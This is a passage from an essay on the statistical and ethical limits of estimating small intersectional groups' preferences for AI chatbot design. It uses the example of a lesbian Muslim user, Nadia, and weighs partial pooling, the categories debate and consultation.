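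A distinctive experience also need not produce a distinctive opinion. In *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity*, Evans, Leckie and colleagues (2024) distinguish what happens to people at an intersection from its effect on a measured outcome. They argue that finding no statistical interaction neither proves nor disproves that intersectional experiences exist. According to *Mental health and substance use among women and men*, the psychologist Lisa Bowleg likewise treats intersectionality as a framework for analysis rather than a theory to test. On this view, a null result does not count against intersectionality, but the first premise still needs evidence for each question.

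The second premise is true of a model without interaction terms, but a model with a term for each cell estimates from the data how far cells usually differ from their predictions. If other cells in Nadia's survey typically differed by 16 points, the estimate for lesbian Muslims would fall to 41 per cent and the range would widen to between 13 and 70. A range that wide accurately reflects how little the survey reveals about the group.

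The third premise is correct, and a tutorial by Evans and colleagues shows how strong the effect can be. It uses simulated blood-sugar readings for 33,000 people in 384 combinations of sex, race, education, income and age. Even in a sample that large, 37 combinations have fewer than ten people. The combinations' own averages range from 23.5 to 53.8, while the pooled estimates range only from 34.2 to 48.1. Much of the lost variation was noise, but probably not all of it. Evans and colleagues add that if the smallest combinations all belong to one minority, that minority's estimates will be pulled further towards the prediction than everyone else's.

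#### Compared with the alternatives

Researchers who don't pool usually leave the group out or report its own average. If the chatbot's developer leaves lesbian Muslims out of the analysis, the chatbot still has to answer Nadia, and it will treat her as it treats most users, which amounts to assuming that she wants what they want. The group's own average, zero out of two, would suggest that no lesbian Muslim wants religion mentioned.

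The legal cases Crenshaw discusses show that both approaches can do harm. The General Motors court relied on the hiring of white women, and the Hughes Helicopters court on figures for Black women alone. The second court found no proof of discrimination in so small a shortfall, since promoting just two Black women would have brought their number up to the expected level. Crenshaw anticipates the complaint that she can't object both to treating Black women the same as others and to treating them differently. She replies that discrimination can happen in many ways, so it is a mistake always to choose one or the other.

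Partial pooling is at least not a fixed rule of that kind. Crenshaw's cases don't show that it strikes the right balance, and it can estimate a very unusual group's values poorly, but it is still a better default than leaving a small group out or averaging two people's answers.

But the objection does rule out the common inference that lesbian Muslims have no distinctive view if their estimate is close to the additive prediction. With two respondents, the model would produce such an estimate whether or not their view was distinctive.

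#### Identities that can't be separated

Some scholars object to adding up separate effects for each identity. They argue that being a lesbian means something different for a Muslim than for an atheist, so there is no separate "lesbian effect" to add. *Intersectionality in Digital Health Literacy and Digital Health Application Use in Germany* claims that multilevel models are consistent with the idea that social positions can't be understood in isolation, yet can still disentangle the separate dimensions. Someone who thinks the dimensions are inseparable would not accept that the models can disentangle them.

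A forecaster can reply that the sum is only a starting point for prediction. It doesn't have to describe how Nadia's identity is put together, just as a forecast of someone's vote from their postcode doesn't have to explain the vote. This reply holds as long as researchers use the model to predict answers, and not to say how much of Nadia's opinion comes from being Muslim and how much from being a lesbian. *Understanding unequal ageing* notes that researchers still disagree about what these models reveal about intersectional disadvantage.

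Question wording can cause a problem that no model can fix. *Methods of intersectional research* (Misra, Curington and Green, 2020) cites Bowleg's warning that wording can limit what researchers discover about intersections. The question in Nadia's survey allows only "yes" or "no". Nadia might want the chatbot to offer an interpretation of Islam that accepts same-sex couples, but neither answer would record this, even if thousands of lesbian Muslims took part.

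### The argument that an average misdescribes the people in a group

The next argument begins with the large disagreement that studies of AI ratings have found among people who share the same identities. Because of it, a single figure for a cell misdescribes many of its members. Researchers can divide the cell to make its members more alike, perhaps separating Sunni lesbians from Shia ones, or women who grew up Muslim from converts. But members of the new cells will disagree too, so there is no natural point at which to stop dividing. The critic concludes that any choice of cell is arbitrary, and that an estimate for it presents an artificial group as real.

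McCall (2005), in *The Complexity of Intersectionality*, describes three ways in which scholars handle such categories:

- The anticategorical approach rejects them. Its supporters regard fixed categories as fictions that simplify social life and help to produce inequality.
- The intracategorical approach studies one neglected group closely, often through life stories or case studies, and pays attention to differences among its members.
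- The intercategorical approach adopts existing categories provisionally in order to compare many groups and measure the inequalities between them.

None of these approaches treats categories as fixed. McCall associates fixed categories with a kind of identity politics that accepts group boundaries uncritically in order to celebrate them. Scholars have challenged the division of people into men and women, or gay and straight, and she writes that in theory every group will eventually be challenged and fractured too. Some anticategorical writers go further and deny that even an individual has a unified identity.

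If they are right, Nadia can't speak for a fixed group and may not have one settled view of her own. A survey could still record what she said on a given day, but a developer would have no grounds for calling the result "the values of lesbian Muslims", however many took part.

#### Categories as tools

McCall defends the provisional use of categories with her own research on American wages in 1989. In Dallas, the pay gap between men and women was smaller than the urban average overall but larger than average among college graduates. Detroit had the opposite pattern. The categories "woman" and "graduate" were crude, but combining them revealed a disadvantage that was not visible in the overall gap. McCall treats complex differences between groups as a hypothesis, so a finer division may reveal nothing more and the broad categories may be good enough.

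Researchers should therefore subdivide a group only as long as the division could change a conclusion and they have the data to detect the change. A label such as "Asian" can be much too broad, since *The Unheeded Layers of Health Inequity* reports that Chinese, Filipino and South Asian people often have markedly different health. Dividing lesbian Muslims by denomination might matter just as much for a question about religious advice, but a survey with only two lesbian Muslims couldn't detect the difference.

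McCall acknowledges that a researcher who uses finer categories for one attribute has to accept less detail on another. *Methodological insights into multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy* describes the same conflict in multilevel models. There are theoretical reasons to use as many cells as possible, but the smallest cells provide little information about their groups. The paper presents creating these cells as a response to the anticategorical approach. That seems generous, because dividing people into hundreds of cells multiplies the categories that anticategorical writers want to take apart.

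#### Reporting the spread of opinion

Researchers can also report more than an average. Evans and colleagues criticize the "tyranny of the averages", which is comparing group averages while neglecting variation within the groups. They prefer the term "social strata" to "groups", partly as a reminder that the labels are provisional. For Nadia's question, a better survey would offer several answers and publish the share of lesbian Muslims who chose each one, along with the uncertainty.

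This is a good answer when a group has many respondents, but it's weaker when a group has few, because the model may use other groups to estimate the spread of opinion as well as the average. The Battese-Harter-Fuller model assumes that people vary by the same amount within every group. Suppose lesbian Muslims rate a reply that mentions religious teaching from 0 to 100, and half give it 10 while the other half give it 90, for an average of 50. If ratings in other groups have a standard deviation of 20, the model would estimate that about two-thirds of lesbian Muslims rate the reply between 30 and 70, when none of them do.

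A more flexible model could allow for different spreads, but only answers from lesbian Muslims could show that they divide into two camps. The intracategorical approach is useful here because long interviews with 15 lesbian Muslims could reveal the two camps and the reasons behind them, though not how many people hold each view. A researcher could then write a survey question that lets people express either position.

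### The argument that prediction is not consultation

The final argument would apply even if researchers could predict every member's answer perfectly:

1. People have a claim to a say in how powerful systems treat them, and matching their preferences doesn't by itself satisfy that claim.
2. A model can predict a group's answers without involving any of its members.
3. A developer with a convincing prediction has less reason to spend money on finding those members.

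A better estimate could therefore make exclusion easier to excuse. Nadia's developer could say it had considered lesbian Muslims even if it had heard from only two or none of them.

A multilevel model can predict how Nadia's group would rate a fixed list of AI behaviours, but not what its members would add to the list. When PRISM participants rated such a list, which included factuality and creativity, 332 of the 1,500 also used a box marked "Other". Kirk and colleagues also asked participants to describe their values in their own words and to write their own principles for an AI model to follow, because they wanted to let people say what mattered about themselves beyond their demographic details.

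Kirk and colleagues also object to treating raters as generic humans, because values are "relational and non-separable from the person, community or operating context". Taken literally, this claim would count against every group estimate, even one based on thousands of the group's own members. A more modest reading is that an answer loses meaning when researchers separate it from the person's circumstances and reasons. For example, two lesbian Muslims might both reject religious advice, one because she has left her mosque and the other because she would rather ask her imam.

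#### Who represents whom

Crenshaw's cases raise the related question of who may represent others. In *Payne v Travenol*, two Black women sued a pharmaceutical company on behalf of all its Black employees. The court wouldn't let them represent Black men. It found extensive racial discrimination at the plant but compensated only the Black women. In the Hughes Helicopters case, the court doubted that a Black woman could represent white women. Crenshaw replies that a white woman may be no better able to represent all women, although courts treated white women's claims as the standard ones.

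Pooling has a similar imbalance. The answers of 400 Muslims, nearly all of them straight, strongly influence the estimate for lesbian Muslims, whose two answers hardly affect the estimate for Muslims as a whole. There's a sound statistical reason for this, but it doesn't give straight Muslims the authority to speak for Nadia, since she didn't choose them and they didn't agree to represent her.

#### Measurement is not consultation either

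This objection applies to any survey that a developer presents as consultation, which may be broader than a critic of multilevel models intends. PRISM's participants spent about 70 minutes on the task and were paid £9 an hour. They supplied data but had no vote on what any developer did with it. Recruiting 400 lesbian Muslims to rate chatbot replies would produce a far better estimate, but it still wouldn't give them a say in the outcome. Consultation would require the developer to let them question its options, explain their reasons and see how it responded.

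It also doesn't make ignorance better than a poor estimate. A developer that knows nothing about lesbian Muslims has no more contact with them than one with a poor estimate of their values, and may not realize that it should consult them.

#### Auditing and deciding

The best reply is to distinguish between using an estimate to audit a system, which means looking for groups it may serve badly, and using one to decide how the system will treat a group.

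Suppose Nadia's developer has built a chatbot that never mentions religious teaching unless the user asks. An estimated 47 per cent of lesbian Muslims favour mentioning it, compared with 25 per cent of women who are neither lesbian nor Muslim. An auditor could take this as a sign that the chatbot might suit the group poorly, and recruit 40 lesbian Muslims to find out. If only 10 per cent of them wanted religion mentioned, the estimate would have been badly wrong, but the error would have cost only $900 at DIVE's rate of pay, plus the expense of finding the participants.

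If the developer had used the same estimate to decide that the chatbot should mention religious teaching to lesbian Muslims, nine in ten of them would have received unwanted advice on a painful subject. The mistake would have harmed these users, and the developer might never have heard about it.

An audit can also do harm if it wrongly clears the system. Pooling makes this more likely, since it can hide an unusual group's dissatisfaction. An auditor should therefore investigate any worrying estimate, without taking a reassuring one as a reason to stop. Members of small groups could also reasonably expect some influence over which groups are audited.

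### Which uses the arguments allow

The table applies the three arguments to estimates for lesbian Muslims based on two respondents:

| Use of the estimate | Distinctive views | Disagreement within the group | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a national average | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, but it isn't consultation |
| Choosing whom to recruit or interview | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if the contact follows |
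| Flagging possible poor service | Allowed, with a range | Allowed | Allowed if members help to interpret it |
| Declaring that the group is well served | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Publishing what the group wants | Only with a range and the number of respondents | Only with the spread of answers | Forbidden if presented as the group's own voice |
| Changing replies to users identified as members | Forbidden | Forbidden, even with a precise average | Forbidden without the group's involvement |

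The national average is the easiest figure to estimate this way, because errors about small groups barely affect it. Lesbian Muslims make up fewer than one in 1,000 adults in England and Wales, so an error of 40 points in their estimate would shift the national figure by less than 0.04 points. The same error could reverse a conclusion about the group itself.

Publishing these estimates takes more care than adding a margin of error. Evans and colleagues warn that researchers who report differences between groups without discussing their causes may encourage readers to treat those differences as innate. A headline that 47 per cent of lesbian Muslims want religious advice would mislead in another way, because the estimate came mostly from people who aren't lesbian Muslims.

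Tailoring replies to individual users is the hardest use of the estimate to defend. Even if 47 per cent were exactly right, a chatbot that treated all lesbian Muslims alike would disappoint at least 47 per cent of them. It would also have to infer Nadia's religion and sexuality, which could put her at risk if she shares a device with her family. For this question, the developer can instead have the chatbot ask users whether they would like a religious perspective, which Nadia could answer without revealing that she is a lesbian or a Muslim.

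Asking won't work for every choice, because a developer has to set some defaults before anyone has expressed a preference, including whether the chatbot offers a religious perspective and which interpretations it presents. Those defaults affect Nadia whether or not anyone has estimated what she wants, so consulting people like her matters most while the developer can still change them.
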